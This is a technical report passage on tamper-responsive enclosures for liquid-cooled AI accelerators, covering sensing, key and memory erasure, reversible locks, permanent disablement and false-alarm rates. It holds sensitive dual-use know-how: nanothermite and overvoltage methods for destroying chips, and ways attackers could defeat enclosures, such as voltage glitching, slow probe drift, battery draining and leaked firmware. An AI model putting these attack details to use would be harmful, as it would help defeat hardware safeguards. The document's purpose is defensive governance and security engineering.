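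The owner controls the outside coolant supply, so they can stop it at will. If overheating alone triggered permanent disablement, a burst pipe in the building could destroy every accelerator it supplied. The enclosure should therefore shut the accelerators down when they overheat, and permanently disable them only when it detects evidence of a breach.

A blocked channel is harder to notice than a stopped pump. If one of 72 accelerators loses its flow, the rack's total flow falls by only about 1 per cent and the outlet temperature hardly changes, so the enclosure has to monitor each chip's temperature. Particles, corrosion and microbes can cause blockages. Bonner, who sells a competing product, points out that water at 45 °C is in the range where microbes grow. Technicians cannot reach the coolant in a sealed inner loop to test or filter it, so the loop needs a filter and a dose of biocide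 that last as long as the enclosure stays closed.

### What anyone has built

There appears to be no public account of a working tamper-responsive enclosure around a liquid-cooled AI accelerator. Engineers have built most of the parts separately:

| Layout | Closest thing in existence | Tamper sensing in that example | Status for AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary between chip and cold plate | Cryptographic modules cooled by conduction | Yes | On paper |
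| Coolant pipes through the wall | Vera Rubin trays with solid front panels | None mentioned | On paper |
| Closed loop with a wall exchanger | GIGABYTE's in-rack cooling unit | None mentioned | On paper |
| Air through gaps in the boundary | Rotating-mesh prototype for a very small computer | Yes | On paper |
| Immersion tank | Four-accelerator server by Hypertec | None mentioned | Not yet a developed proposal |

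The immersion server that StorageReview describes has no top cover, so that the fluid can reach its parts. Any tamper protection would have to come from the tank.

Meggitt Defense's *Advanced Thermal Enclosure Assembly*, a box for electronics in ground combat vehicles, removes 1 to 5 kilowatts from 11 circuit cards using liquid that flows through its sidewalls and stays away from the electronics. At 5 kilowatts, each card gives off about 450 watts on average, less than half as much as one B200. Heat can therefore leave a closed housing through liquid-cooled walls, but a Rubin tray would need a much better path for heat from its chips to those walls.

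Private Machines has come closest to a tamper-responsive server. NIST's *Certificate #3932* covers the company's ENFORCER R1, a key-management module in a level 4 enclosure that erases its keys as soon as someone tampers with it. HashiCorp's partner listing, *Private Machines*, describes the related ENFORCER SRX1 as a cloud-ready server with full anti-tamper protection. Neither document gives cooling figures, so it is unclear how much heat the design could remove.

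Work on AI hardware is at an earlier stage. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware among the field's unsolved problems. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Happel for tamper-proof accelerator enclosures. MIRI's enclosure for eight racks has no prototype, and MIRI expects that parties to an agreement would want to build and attack one before trusting it. TamperSec, the company that jonathan h describes, has advertised for an engineer to design and prototype its hardware, but does not appear to have published any thermal results.

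## What happens to the chips when the enclosure trips

An enclosure that detects a break-in has to erase its secrets before the attacker reaches them. Some designs also have to permanently disable the accelerators. IBM's 4769, a plug-in cryptographic coprocessor, is a useful model for the erasure. NIST's *Certificate #4079* rates it at level 4 under a standard that NIST is retiring, so NIST has moved the certificate to a historical list.

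### From the sensor reading to the report

In its security policy for the 4769, IBM (2021) distinguishes hard tampers, which erase the module's secrets, from soft tampers, which only hold the module in reset until conditions return to normal. Hard tampers include a cut or short circuit in the mesh, a temperature below about −38 °C or above 90 °C, a supply voltage far above normal, a battery below 2.4 volts, and an attempt to change the tamper controller's settings. Soft tampers include a temperature above 83 °C and a slightly low supply voltage. An AI enclosure needs a similar distinction, because a failed cooling pump should not trigger the same response as someone drilling into the enclosure.

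The closer the wall is to the secrets, the faster the circuit has to act. A tool punched through Immler and colleagues' cover at 1 metre a second would cross the 7.4 mm behind it in 7.4 milliseconds. In a chip-level enclosure the gap may be less than a millimetre, which leaves under a millisecond at the same speed. The reading, the decision and the key erasure all have to fit into this time. Petrie and Aarne put the response time of live sensing at close to a millisecond. The radio prototypes took a quarter of a second or more per measurement, so they would need a mesh as backup against a fast tool.

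The later steps can take longer. For an enclosure around AI accelerators, a reasonable order would be:

| Step | Time available | Energy source |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sensors and decide | About a millisecond | Battery |
| Erase the keys | A few milliseconds after the breach | Battery |
| Overwrite working data | Tens of milliseconds | Main supply, or a capacitor if the mains is off |
| Cut power to the accelerators | As soon as the overwriting ends | Battery, to open the switch |
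| Disable the accelerators, if the design includes this | Before a tool can reach the trigger's wiring | Capacitor |
| Report the trip | Seconds | Battery |

The enclosure reports the trip last so that network delays can't hold up erasure. The attacker may also have unplugged the network cable, so people monitoring the enclosure from outside must be able to detect a trip from the absence of messages. Power must stay on long enough for the accelerators to overwrite their memory, but no longer, because the attacker could use them for computation while they are running.

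### Erasing keys in battery-backed memory

A key in flash memory survives without power, so an attacker can switch the machine off and extract the key at leisure. Battery-backed static memory (SRAM) avoids this, and the 4769 has a dedicated chip of this kind that its tamper circuit can clear very quickly, though sources differ on the exact time. *Operational Management Manual for the CEX7* (Smith, Arnold and Kisley, 2021) gives 100 nanoseconds, while IBM's security policy gives less than a millisecond in one place and "within milliseconds" in another. The shortest figure may cover only the time to clear the memory, not the time to detect the tampering. Any of the three is fast enough for a gap of several millimetres.

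Erasing one small key can make a large amount of encrypted data unreadable. Thales' *HSM Zeroization* explains that the company's Luna modules store keys and other objects in encrypted form and decrypt them into volatile memory only for use. Zeroization clears that memory and destroys the key that encrypts the stored objects. An AI server could protect the model weights on its drives the same way, erasing a 32-byte key instead of terabytes of files. The owner would need another copy of the weights elsewhere, encrypted under a different key.

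This works only if the erasing circuit works, and Immler and colleagues point out that the circuit can fail when storage is battery-backed. A designer can reduce the risk by giving the circuit two independent ways to clear the memory, such as an active overwrite and a switch that connects the memory's supply to ground.

### Data that lingers in memory

Removing power does not erase memory at once. High-bandwidth memory is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as charge on a capacitor and has to refresh that charge many times a second. Without power, much of the data can survive for seconds at room temperature, and for minutes or longer if the memory is chilled. In SRAM, a key stored for years can leave a physical trace even after erasure, so careful designers make the circuit flip the stored bits from time to time.

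Model weights in high-bandwidth memory are the hardest data to erase. Unless the accelerator encrypts this memory, which is costly, the enclosure has to overwrite the weights themselves. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory and can write about 3 terabytes a second:

80 × 10⁹ ÷ (3 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.027 seconds

Overwriting the memory takes 27 milliseconds, which uses about 19 joules at the chip's 700-watt rating. A capacitor inside the enclosure could supply that if someone had cut the mains. But the accelerator's own memory controller has to do the overwriting, so it must still work and run firmware that nobody has tampered with. Otherwise, the weights disappear only as the memory loses its charge, and a thief has a few seconds to chill the chip and slow that loss.

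*CODIC* (2021) proposes a defence inside the memory chip. Small changes to the circuit that refreshes DRAM would make the chip destroy its contents every time it powers on, before anyone can read them. An attacker who cut the power and restarted the memory in their own equipment would find nothing. The defence requires new memory chips that reliably detect when they have just been switched on, and it does not protect against someone who probes the memory while the power stays on.

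### The running job

A trip during a training run usually stops the whole run, because the accelerators exchange results at every step and cannot continue with some of them missing. The operator has to replace the lost machines with spares and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a trip destroys 15 minutes of work on average. On 10,000 accelerators that is 2,500 accelerator-hours, plus the time to restart.

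The checkpoint has to be readable after the trip. If the only key to it was inside the tripped enclosure, zeroization leaves the checkpoint permanently unreadable, so several enclosures, or a key server elsewhere, should hold a copy of the key. A trip is less disruptive for a finished model that is answering users' requests, because other copies of the model can take over and the affected users only have to resend their requests.

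### Alarms and erased identity keys

The mildest response is an alarm. In Petrie and Aarne's "all OK" scheme, accelerators regularly signal that all is well, and a missing signal triggers the alarm. Each signal has to carry a signature over a fresh number so that an attacker can't replay recorded ones. The message volume is manageable, since 100,000 accelerators each reporting once a minute would send fewer than 1,700 messages a second. But network faults also interrupt the signals, so staff have to investigate many harmless gaps, and an attacker with a few uninterrupted hours may finish tampering before anyone arrives.

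Erasing the chip's identity key is a stronger response. The accelerator may still compute at full speed, but it can no longer sign reports that other parties will accept. This makes the chip of little use to its owner if an agreement counts only verified computing, but a state that has openly left the agreement would find it as useful as before.

Designers can choose whether a chip still runs after its keys are erased. IBM's 4769 cannot start up without the erased secrets, so zeroization permanently disables it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest an equivalent for accelerators, in which the tamper circuit deletes a key that the chip needs to boot.

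### Locks that an authorised party can open

A reversible lock stops the chip but allows it to be restored later. Thales' Luna modules work this way. According to Thales' *Tamper Events*, a Luna module locks after overheating, removal of the card or intrusion into the chassis. It then accepts only commands to view its status or clear the tamper condition. With the default settings, the customer's security officer has to clear the condition before the module returns to normal. If the lock were used to enforce rules on AI chips, the owner could not have that power, because the owner may be the attacker. A regulator, the manufacturer or a group of states would have to hold it.

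A more thorough lock is built into the chip itself. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that spreads thousands of small security blocks across each accelerator. Each block keeps a usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to the authorising party, probably through the chip's owner. That party signs a licence that is valid only for that number, and the block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops a small piece of logic that the chip needs to work, such as a switch that routes data.

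An attacker cannot reuse old licences because the number changes every time. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an earlier one is about 10⁻²⁵ (36 × 10¹² ÷ 2¹²⁸).

An enclosure could use these blocks as its tamper response without much extra hardware. A brief power cut resets every allowance to zero, and the authorising party can withhold new licences until an inspector has examined the unit. The enclosure should also be able to clear the allowances directly, because an attacker might connect another power supply to keep the chip running on a licence with days left.

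This design needs a new chip, and it depends on keys held elsewhere. If the authorising party lost its signing keys, every chip would stop for good, and anyone who stole the keys could unlock all the chips. Petrie recommends backups in several places, a quorum of parties that must sign together, and different keys for different batches of chips.

Existing chips might support a weaker version. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes firmware that stops a chip from running unless it has an unused licence. Chips could support this within a year if they can verify firmware, reject older versions and store a few values securely. NVIDIA's documents suggest that the H100 can do all three. Petrie, who worked on the firmware approach before working on the security blocks, warns that a physical attack on a single weak point could defeat it.

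### Permanent disablement

O'Gara and colleagues note that destroying a chip's ability to compute is harder than deleting data, because the tamper circuit has to do irreparable physical damage. Reuel and colleagues find little evidence so far that tamper-proofing works in practice, and there is even less evidence for destroying a whole accelerator. Petrie and Aarne describe three methods for doing so.

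The simplest is a capacitor that charges during normal operation and, on a trip, discharges into the chip at a voltage its transistors cannot withstand. The energy needed is probably modest. A 10-millifarad capacitor at 54 volts, the voltage of a Vera Rubin busbar, stores:

½ × 0.01 × 54² ≈ 15 joules

This is about as much energy as a 2,300-watt accelerator uses in six milliseconds at full power, delivered at many times its normal voltage. The method suits a retrofit because it needs no change to the accelerator. It would be a poor choice for a chip-level enclosure, because an attacker could fit a clamp to the power connections outside the enclosure to absorb the surge before touching the wall.

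The surge must also do enough damage. Manufacturers routinely sell large chips with some faulty units switched off, so a surge that burned out only part of an accelerator could leave it slower but still working. Petrie and Aarne cite no test of the method on an accelerator. The main hazard is fire, because a chip with an internal short circuit could draw a huge current from the busbar. To prevent this, the enclosure should disconnect the board before firing the capacitor.

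Antifuses are a cleaner method, with no blast and little heat, but the accelerator's manufacturer has to build them in. An antifuse is a one-time memory cell that starts as an open circuit and becomes a permanent connection when a high voltage breaks down its insulation. A designer could scatter thousands or millions of them through the accelerator and make the chip work only while they hold a particular pattern of open and connected cells. When the enclosure trips, the tamper circuit would connect the remaining open cells, which breaks the pattern and permanently disables the chip.

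If each antifuse cell took 10 microseconds to write, writing a million of them one at a time would take 10 seconds, so the chip would have to write many at once. In his work on off-switches, Petrie notes that writing to antifuses depends on an external high-voltage source that an attacker might disable. That source should therefore be inside the boundary, with its own stored energy.

Hunt-Schroeder's dissertation, *Enhancing Chip Security With Physical Unclonable Functions And Self-Destruction*, reports circuits that physically destroy the part of a chip from which it derives its key. It draws on test chips from three manufacturing processes, the most advanced of which is TSMC's 3-nanometre process. One technique uses a strong current to move metal atoms out of place in the wiring. Another, described in Tom's Hardware's *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'*, applies 2.5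 volts to transistors meant for less than 1 volt. The excess voltage breaks down the transistors' insulation and causes short circuits, according to Columbia University's *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes*. This is good evidence that a modern chip can destroy its own key beyond repair. The destruction was shown on a small scale, though, and an accelerator has tens of billions of transistors and may still compute without its key.

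The most violent option is to destroy the chip with a reactive material such as nanothermite, a mixture of very fine metal and metal-oxide particles that burns extremely fast. In *Nanothermite based anti-tamping technology*, Sevely, Assié-Souleille and colleagues (2023) printed a layer of aluminium and copper oxide, mixed with a copper compound, onto chips. A capacitor ignites the layer in less than 50 microseconds, and 400 milligrams destroyed a silicon chip of about 120 cubic millimetres in less than 10 milliseconds. The layer can be added without redesigning the chip.

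The team designed the layer for memory chips that hold classified data, which are much smaller than an accelerator. The two main pieces of silicon in a B200 cover about 16 square centimetres. At the usual thickness of 0.775 mm, their volume is about ten times that of the test chip. Scaling the layer's mass by chip volume gives 4 grams per accelerator and nearly 300 grams for a rack of 72. The layer would also sit between the silicon and the cold plate, so it would have to conduct over a kilowatt of heat for years without degrading or igniting.

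Destroying the chips with pyrotechnic charges would put staff and buildings at some risk. A burst cold plate could spray coolant onto live conductors, and shippers and insurers would probably treat each rack as a pyrotechnic device. Placing a small charge over one irreplaceable part of the chip would reduce the amount of pyrotechnic material, but an attacker would then know which part to protect.

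A heat-expanding polymer can break a chip without a flame. *Self-destructible electronics is a Mission Impossible no more* (KAUST, Saudi Arabia, 2017) describes a polymer layer that swells to about seven times its volume above 80 °C and cracks a thin silicon chip in less than 10 seconds. This layer would be poorly suited to an accelerator, whose silicon can run hotter than 80 °C in normal use. Other polymers can change the activation temperature, but 10 seconds is slow, and an accelerator's silicon is thick. O'Gara and colleagues also mention releasing acid onto the chip, but this requires storing acid above expensive electronics.

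None of these methods reliably erases model weights. A surge or charge that destroys the processor may leave the memory stacks beside it intact, and the weights stored there take time to fade. The enclosure therefore has to erase data before it destroys any hardware.

### Losing the key to essential firmware

An enclosure can also disable a chip without damaging it, if something the chip needs to start is encrypted and tampering destroys the key. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting calibration constants, the settings that make a chip's input and output circuits work. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting the firmware with a key that comes from a PUF in the enclosure wall. Neither approach needs a capacitor in the tamper circuit.

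Petrie and Aarne also raise the main objection. Every accelerator of the same model can run the same firmware, so a state needs only one readable copy to revive all the chips whose enclosures it has opened. A rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy.

One response is to encrypt data that differs from chip to chip, such as calibration constants that the factory measures separately for each one. A leaked set of constants would then revive only one chip. The tuning procedure could still leak, and the state could then repeat the measurements itself, so this protection would delay the state but not stop it. If tuning took an hour per chip, 10,000 chips would take one test machine over a year, but twelve machines could finish in five weeks.

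Designers could also tie the firmware to the enclosure. The chip could hold a fingerprint of its enclosure's key in fuses and start only when it receives a key that matches. A leaked copy of the firmware would then fail even though it carried the manufacturer's genuine signature. The weak point is the comparison, which a well-timed voltage disturbance might defeat. Repeating the check several times makes this harder.

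The manufacturer could also make the leaked copy less useful by requiring licences in every official version of the firmware. The stolen firmware would not run without them, and removing the requirement would invalidate the signature. The chip's protection against older versions blocks firmware released before this requirement. But if a thief obtained even one signed test version without the licence check, perhaps from an engineer's computer, they could run the chips without licences.

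Petrie's security blocks avoid the problem because they store no secrets, only public keys, which can check a licence but not create one. Even after publishing the chip's full design, an attacker would still have to alter thousands of circuits on each accelerator. The blocks are the best option for chips not yet designed. Licensed firmware and individual constants are the realistic choices for chips already in data centres, though a state that expects to break an agreement openly could probably overcome both.

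### What the owner is left with

| Response | The chip afterwards | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm or missing "all OK" signal | Works normally, under suspicion | Inspection |
| Identity key erased | Computes but cannot prove its identity | Inspection, then new keys and a new certificate |
| Reversible lock | Does not compute | New licence from the authorised party |
| Boot or firmware key erased | Does not start | Re-provisioning, if the design allows it |
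| Physical disablement | Scrap | Replacement |

Re-provisioning means giving the chip a new identity. Each IBM module generates a key pair at the end of manufacturing, and IBM signs a certificate for the public key. An authorised workshop could repeat this process for an accelerator after inspecting it and re-sealing the enclosure. IBM does not offer re-provisioning for a tripped 4769. Smith and colleagues state that a tripped module cannot be repaired and can run only diagnostics, which reveal no secrets.

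Erasing secrets can also leave unwanted software in place. Thales' *Tampering or Decommissioning the HSM* warns that custom code on its ProtectServer modules survives a tamper event. If that code changes how users log in, the event locks them out permanently and the module has to go back to Thales. An accelerator that is meant to be recoverable should therefore reset its firmware to a known version when it erases its keys.

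The old certificate must be revoked as well, even if the enclosure erased its private key, because the attacker may have copied the key just before the erasure and could then sign false reports from another machine. The revocation also has to reach other accelerators. In Petrie and Aarne's proposed scheme for forming clusters, each guarantee processor either gets approval for its partners from a central service or looks up their public keys in a local table. A central service can block a revoked chip at once, but someone has to update the local tables, which may take a while in a data centre cut off from the internet.

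Smith and colleagues cite a banking industry standard under which all keys in a lost or stolen module count as compromised, along with any keys derived from them or encrypted under them. For an accelerator, that includes the session keys of every machine that was sending it data. Those machines should replace their keys immediately, even though the trip may turn out to be false.

Investigators then have to find out whether an attack caused the trip. IBM advises administrators to check the type of tamper event the module reports and compare it with other logs. An AI enclosure should record the time, the sensor and the last few seconds of readings in memory that the response does not erase. This memory should be well away from any reactive material, because a burnt chip preserves little evidence. The record must not contain secrets, since the attacker may read it before investigators do.

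The record matters for liability as well as security. In its installation manual for the 4769, IBM warns that a trip caused "by tampering or accident" is permanent. A customer who ships a module is "ultimately responsible" for protecting it, according to IBM's *Transporting a coprocessor* (2021). Owners of AI hardware would find such terms much harder to accept, because one false trip at rack level could write off 72 accelerators. An ordinary warranty may not cover the loss, since it would normally exclude damage from tampering, and a false trip looks like tampering until someone proves otherwise. A fair contract might make the enclosure's maker pay if investigators find the wall intact, and the owner pay if they find it breached. Under a treaty, the parties could share the cost of false trips through a common fund, but they would first have to agree on who examines the tripped hardware.

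### Matching the response to the purpose

If the goal is to verify how a covert adversary has used its chips, the enclosure only needs to raise an alarm and erase the identity key when it trips. The adversary wants to keep looking compliant, which it cannot do with chips that have stopped responding or lost their certificates. Destroying the hardware would add cost for little gain.

Protecting model weights requires erasing keys and memory as fast as possible. The thief is less interested in the accelerator itself, and the operator, who is the victim, will want it back in service after an inspection.

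A reversible lock suits licensing and export controls. A smuggled chip stops working when its licence runs out, whether or not anyone knows where it is. If the enclosure trips by mistake, a legitimate owner loses days of work instead of the hardware. The lock has to be strong enough that unlocking chips in bulk costs more than it is worth.

The hardest case is a state that may openly abandon a limit on its future training, because it would not care about certificates or return a locked chip for inspection. Against such a state, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator permanently, or the chip needs a built-in lock that the state cannot defeat on thousands of units. For accelerators already in service, capacitor discharge is the most plausible method, but somebody should test it on real hardware before any agreement relies on it.

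### Keeping the trigger away from the guarantee processor

A more destructive response makes its trigger more dangerous, so Petrie and colleagues separate the tamper circuit from the guarantee processor. That processor has a network connection, runs general-purpose code and may install new firmware every three months. If it could fire the capacitors, a single software flaw or stolen update key could destroy every accelerator in a country. The tamper circuit should have fixed logic, inputs only from its own sensors, and a one-way signal to report trips to the guarantee processor.

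IBM made a different choice for its bank customers. The 4769 accepts a signed command that triggers its tamper response, though each command works on only one module and IBM has to help create it. This is reasonable when the customer trusts the manufacturer, but a state would hardly accept accelerators that a foreign company could destroy by sending a command. Reversible locks also let an outside authorising party stop accelerators by withholding licences, but the owner can use the chips again if the dispute ends.

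Even with separate wiring, someone who hacked a data centre's building controls could remotely set off a sensor inside the enclosure by overheating the racks or interrupting their power. This is another reason to disable the chips permanently only on evidence of a breach, such as a cut mesh.

A flat battery is harder to classify. IBM treats it as a hard tamper, but if accelerators followed the same rule, a long power cut or long storage could destroy thousands of them. If the enclosure ignored a flat battery, an attacker could drain it and then open the wall without triggering a response. A compromise is to erase the keys and lock the chip, but not destroy it, while the battery still has a little charge. An owner with an honest explanation can then have the chip restored. A government that drains the battery on purpose can still open the enclosure without setting off the capacitor, so the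 lock in the silicon has to be secure on its own.

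## Preventing false alarms in shipping and in service

After a false trip, one without an attack, the owner can lose anything from a few days' use of a rack to the rack itself. False trips also weaken protection over time, because people switch off alarms that keep sounding for no reason. One family of smartcard processors had a circuit that detected an unusually slow clock, a sign that someone was stepping through the chip's operations one by one. But the clock also fluctuates wildly while a card powers up, which caused so many false alarms that the card's operating system stopped using the circuit. This left many cards open to the attack.

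### Innocent causes and their traces

A drill damages one spot in milliseconds. Most innocent causes leave a different pattern, so a circuit that records several kinds of data can often tell them apart:

| Cause | Typical trace | What an attack would look like instead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat swing | All mesh panels drift together over minutes | A few electrodes change at once |
| Vibration or shock | Switches or connectors open for milliseconds, then close | An opened lid stays open |
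| Fans | The radio response jumps to a new level when a fan starts | The response changes with no change in fan speed |
| Ageing | Readings drift over months, mostly at folds and joints | The change is sudden |
| Coolant leak or condensation | A leak sensor reacts, then short circuits spread from the lowest panels | Damage starts anywhere, with no moisture |
| Power loss | Supply voltage falls across a whole row at the same instant | One rack loses power |
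| Flat battery | Voltage falls slowly, at a similar rate in every unit of that age | One battery drains much faster than the rest |

Heat is the best-studied cause of false alarms. In Immler and colleagues' capacitive covers, the average capacitance follows temperature closely enough that it could serve as a rough thermometer. The circuit can therefore compare each capacitance value with the average and ignore any shift they all share. After this correction, temperature typically pushed fewer than three to five of the 128 values out of range. That is well below the 23 disturbed by a drilled hole, but not far from the eight that were still wrong after a repair.

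Radio readings depend on what the machine is doing, but Staat and colleagues found that the readings stayed fairly steady in each state and moved back towards an earlier level when the processors went idle. A designer can therefore record a separate reference for each normal state. The enclosure must then determine which state the machine is in, and an attacker who controls the workload can choose the state in which the radio is least sensitive.

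The reference measurement needs to be renewed occasionally as the enclosure ages. Immler and colleagues suggest remeasuring the cover in the field if necessary. Staat and colleagues suggest gradually updating the radio reference, but warn that this method needs more study because attackers might exploit it. If an intruder moved a probe slowly enough, the system might absorb each small change into the reference.

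Coolant faults are specific to AI hardware and have been studied little. Water conducts electricity and greatly raises the capacitance between two tracks, so a wet mesh can look like a damaged one. A waterproof coating over the mesh would help prevent these false alarms, alongside the automatic leak shutdown.

### Shipping an armed enclosure

According to IBM, each 4769 card leaves the factory armed, with a certified device key already in its battery-backed memory, so the card is permanently disabled if its tamper response triggers in transit. Immler and colleagues note that peak temperatures and vibration are harsher in transport than in normal operation, which makes false alarms more likely. Manufacturers therefore usually send such modules by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs.

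IBM allows the card to be shipped at −34 to +60 °C and operated at +5 to +40 °C. The card trips at about −38 °C, so a shipment at the lowest permitted temperature is only about 4 degrees from destroying it. IBM recommends shipping the card in its original box with foam, a drying agent and gel packs that have been kept at room temperature beforehand. It gives the same advice for carrying a card in an aircraft hold or leaving it in a parked car.

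A rack is a very different object to ship. ServerNews' *Фото дня* (2026), on a delivery to Microsoft, puts a Vera Rubin rack at about 1.8 tonnes and describes it as fragile enough to need special transport. Its weight rules out ordinary parcel services, but it makes temperature easier to control. Suppose the rack stores about 500 joules per kilogram per degree, a typical value for metal, and travels in a crate with 12 square metres of 5 cm foam. The crate loses about 7 watts for each degree of difference from the outside air. If the rack starts at 20 °C and the air is at −20 °C, it cools at first by:

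7 × 40 ÷ (1,800 × 500) ≈ 0.0003 °C per second, or about 1 °C an hour

A 300-gram card in a small box with the same foam would start cooling at about 2 °C a minute, so it needs gel packs. The rack could probably spend a day in the cold without them. Its outer walls would cool faster than the rest of it, so any temperature sensor that can trigger the tamper response should sit deep inside.

Shock and battery life are harder problems. In a few of the capacitive covers, bending the flaps appears to have caused tiny cracks in the copper tracks, and a truck journey would flex the joints between a rack's panels thousands of times. The battery also has to last through customs delays and storage. A full set of capacitive measuring circuits would draw 270 watts, which over three weeks in transit adds up to about 136 kilowatt-hours, more than most electric car batteries hold. An armed rack would therefore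 need a much simpler circuit for the journey, such as one that only checks for cut tracks.

The alternative is to ship the rack unarmed, with no secret keys inside and any destructive capacitors uncharged, and to arm it at the data centre. A bump on the road then leads to an inspection at most. However, the enclosure can't react if someone plants a device in transit. A PUF mesh partly fixes this, because the first start-up after delivery would reveal any damage to the wall, provided that the journey does not change the mesh too much. For racks, this approach, combined with seals and a guarded truck, looks more practical than keeping the alarm live in transit.

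Batteries remain a source of false trips after delivery. The 4769 gives a low-battery warning below 2.75 volts, only 0.35 volts above the level at which its security policy counts a tamper. To change the two coin cells, a technician must first power the card through a USB cable, and fitting a cell the wrong way round can erase the memory. If technicians made a fatal slip once in 1,000 battery changes and changed batteries every five years, this alone would cause one false trip per 5,000 enclosure-years. (An enclosure-year is one enclosure in service for one year.)

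### Setting the threshold

A low threshold catches smaller intrusions but also reacts to more harmless changes. The laboratory version of Anti-Tamper Radio takes a reading every 250 milliseconds, which makes 126 million readings a year. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators fills about 1,389 racks with NVIDIA's 72 accelerators each. With one sensor system per rack, the fleet produces:

1,389 × 126 million ≈ 1.75 × 10¹¹ readings a year

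If readings were independent, one false trip a year across the fleet would allow a chance of about 6 × 10⁻¹² per reading.

A short test cannot demonstrate such a low false-alarm rate. When a test of *n* independent trials produces no failures, the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95 per cent confidence. Ten days at four readings a second gives about 3.5 million readings, so a test with no false alarms would only put the rate below about 10⁻⁶ per reading. That bound is more than 100,000 times too high. A system at that rate would trip about 110 times a year in every rack.

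The published radio tests support even less than this, because the threshold was chosen after seeing the data. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues set it at the largest deviation they had measured without tampering, which guarantees zero false alarms in that data. Suppose someone did this with ten days of readings and then ran the system for ten more days under the same conditions. The largest deviation of the twenty days would be equally likely to fall in either half, so there would be an even chance of at least one false alarm in the second half.

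If the noise followed a normal distribution, raising the threshold from about 4.8 to 6.8 standard deviations would be enough to reduce the chance of a false alarm from 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻¹². In practice, a loose cable or a failing pump can produce a deviation far beyond anything in the test data.

Random noise need not cause false alarms in a capacitive mesh. One of the live checks used by Immler and colleagues trips when the capacitance changes by 15 per cent, or about 7.5 picofarads. The measurement noise is about 0.03 picofarads, 250 times smaller, so it will essentially never trip this check. Any false trip will come from a physical fault such as a crack, a wet connector or a broken amplifier.

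### Repeated readings and votes among sensors

Consecutive readings are not independent. Staat and colleagues distinguish measurement noise, which comes from the receiver and averages out to zero, from environmental noise, which comes from fans, vibration and thermal expansion and can drift. A hot afternoon may raise thousands of readings in a row. Their ten-day test produced 3.5 million readings over about 80 cycles of processor load, and the number of cycles is a better guide to how many independent trials the test held.

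Requiring several high readings in a row works well against measurement noise. If each reading has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being falsely high, the chance of two in a row is 10⁻¹², which is low enough for the fleet. This hardly helps with a fan that stays on, because the fan can keep successive readings high. Each extra radio reading also gives an intruder another quarter of a second. A mesh circuit that takes one reading per millisecond could wait for three high readings and still respond before a fast tool crossed a gap of several millimetres.

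Sensors of different kinds help more, because fewer innocent causes affect all of them. Suppose a rack has a mesh, a radio and a set of switches, and each gives a one-minute false alarm every ten years. If any one of them can trip the enclosure, it has a false trip about every three years. If two must alarm at once, independent false alarms would trip it only about once in nine million years, but something that affects several sensors, such as a burst hose, will trip it first. If only one false alarm in 100 has such a shared cause, the enclosure has a false trip about once in 1,000 years.

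Requiring sensors to agree also makes attacks easier. If each of three sensors independently detects 95 per cent of intrusions, the chance of missing one is about 0.01 per cent when any sensor can trip the enclosure and 0.7 per cent when two must agree. If an attacker can defeat one sensor, the second figure rises to about 10 per cent, because both of the others must then detect the intrusion. Petrie and Aarne suggest a distributed network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker has no single point to target. That rule is right for erasing keys, which is easy to undo if the owner can get new ones. Destroying the accelerators should require agreement between at least two kinds of sensor.

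### Most trips will be false

Even a reliable enclosure will mostly raise false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose there is one attack per 10,000 enclosure-years and one false trip per 1,000, and that the enclosure detects every attack. Over 10,000 enclosure-years there will be one real trip and ten false ones, so the share of trips that are attacks is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 9%

The fleet of 1,389 racks would have about 1.4 false trips a year and one attack every seven years. Before the first attack, staff might have investigated ten trips and found nothing. Reducing false trips to one per 100,000 enclosure-years would raise the share of trips caused by real attacks to 91 per cent. Better detection cannot do this, because the calculation already assumes that the enclosure detects every attack.

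A dishonest owner can also pass off real tampering as false trips. If 1.4 false trips are expected each year, five or more would occur by chance in only about one year in 70, so an inspector would have good reason to suspect tampering. Three trips would be unremarkable, but one or two of them could be real. If the false-trip rate were ten times higher, an owner could hide several more. Inspectors therefore need to examine the wall after every trip, even when the explanation is familiar.

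### The price of losing a rack

Morgan Stanley estimates that large cloud companies pay about $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack, up from about $4 million for the previous generation, Tom's Hardware reports. PC Gamer notes that this is the buyers' price, not NVIDIA's cost to build the rack. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports that the bank Bernstein expects a higher price of $9.1 million because memory is becoming more expensive.

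If a false trip only erases keys, the main loss is time. *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, a Chinese-language account by 卜 of Bernstein's estimate, gives servers and network equipment a useful life of four to six years. A $7.8 million rack that depreciates over five years loses about $4,300 of value a day, so a week out of service for inspection and new keys costs about $30,000, plus wages. The interrupted training run adds little, since the 2,500 accelerator-hours lost in the earlier example of a 10,000-accelerator job are worth about $6,000 at the same rate.

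Permanent disablement could cost the whole $7.8 million. The owner might save the cabinet, switches and drives, but Bernstein's figures put the accelerators at $3.96 million per rack and their high-bandwidth memory at another $1.09 million, so at least $5 million would be gone. The table assumes a total loss at the lower price, and one false trip per 1,000 enclosure-years:

| | Key erasure, one week's outage | Permanent disablement |
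|---|---|---|
| One false trip | $30,000 | $7.8 million |
| Average for 1,389 racks | $42,000 a year | $10.8 million a year |
| All 1,389 racks at once | $42 million | $10.8 billion |

If false trips permanently disabled the hardware, they would cost an average of 0.1 per cent of the fleet's price each year, or 0.5 per cent over five years. That is below the 1 to 2 per cent that Petrie and Aarne guess is tolerable for the whole system in typical scenarios. At one false trip per 100 enclosure-years, the five-year cost would be 5 per cent, which is their limit where regulation demands the system. Smaller enclosures would not change the average if each had the same false-trip rate, because a fleet with 18 times as many enclosures would have 18 times as many false trips but lose one eighteenth as much in each.

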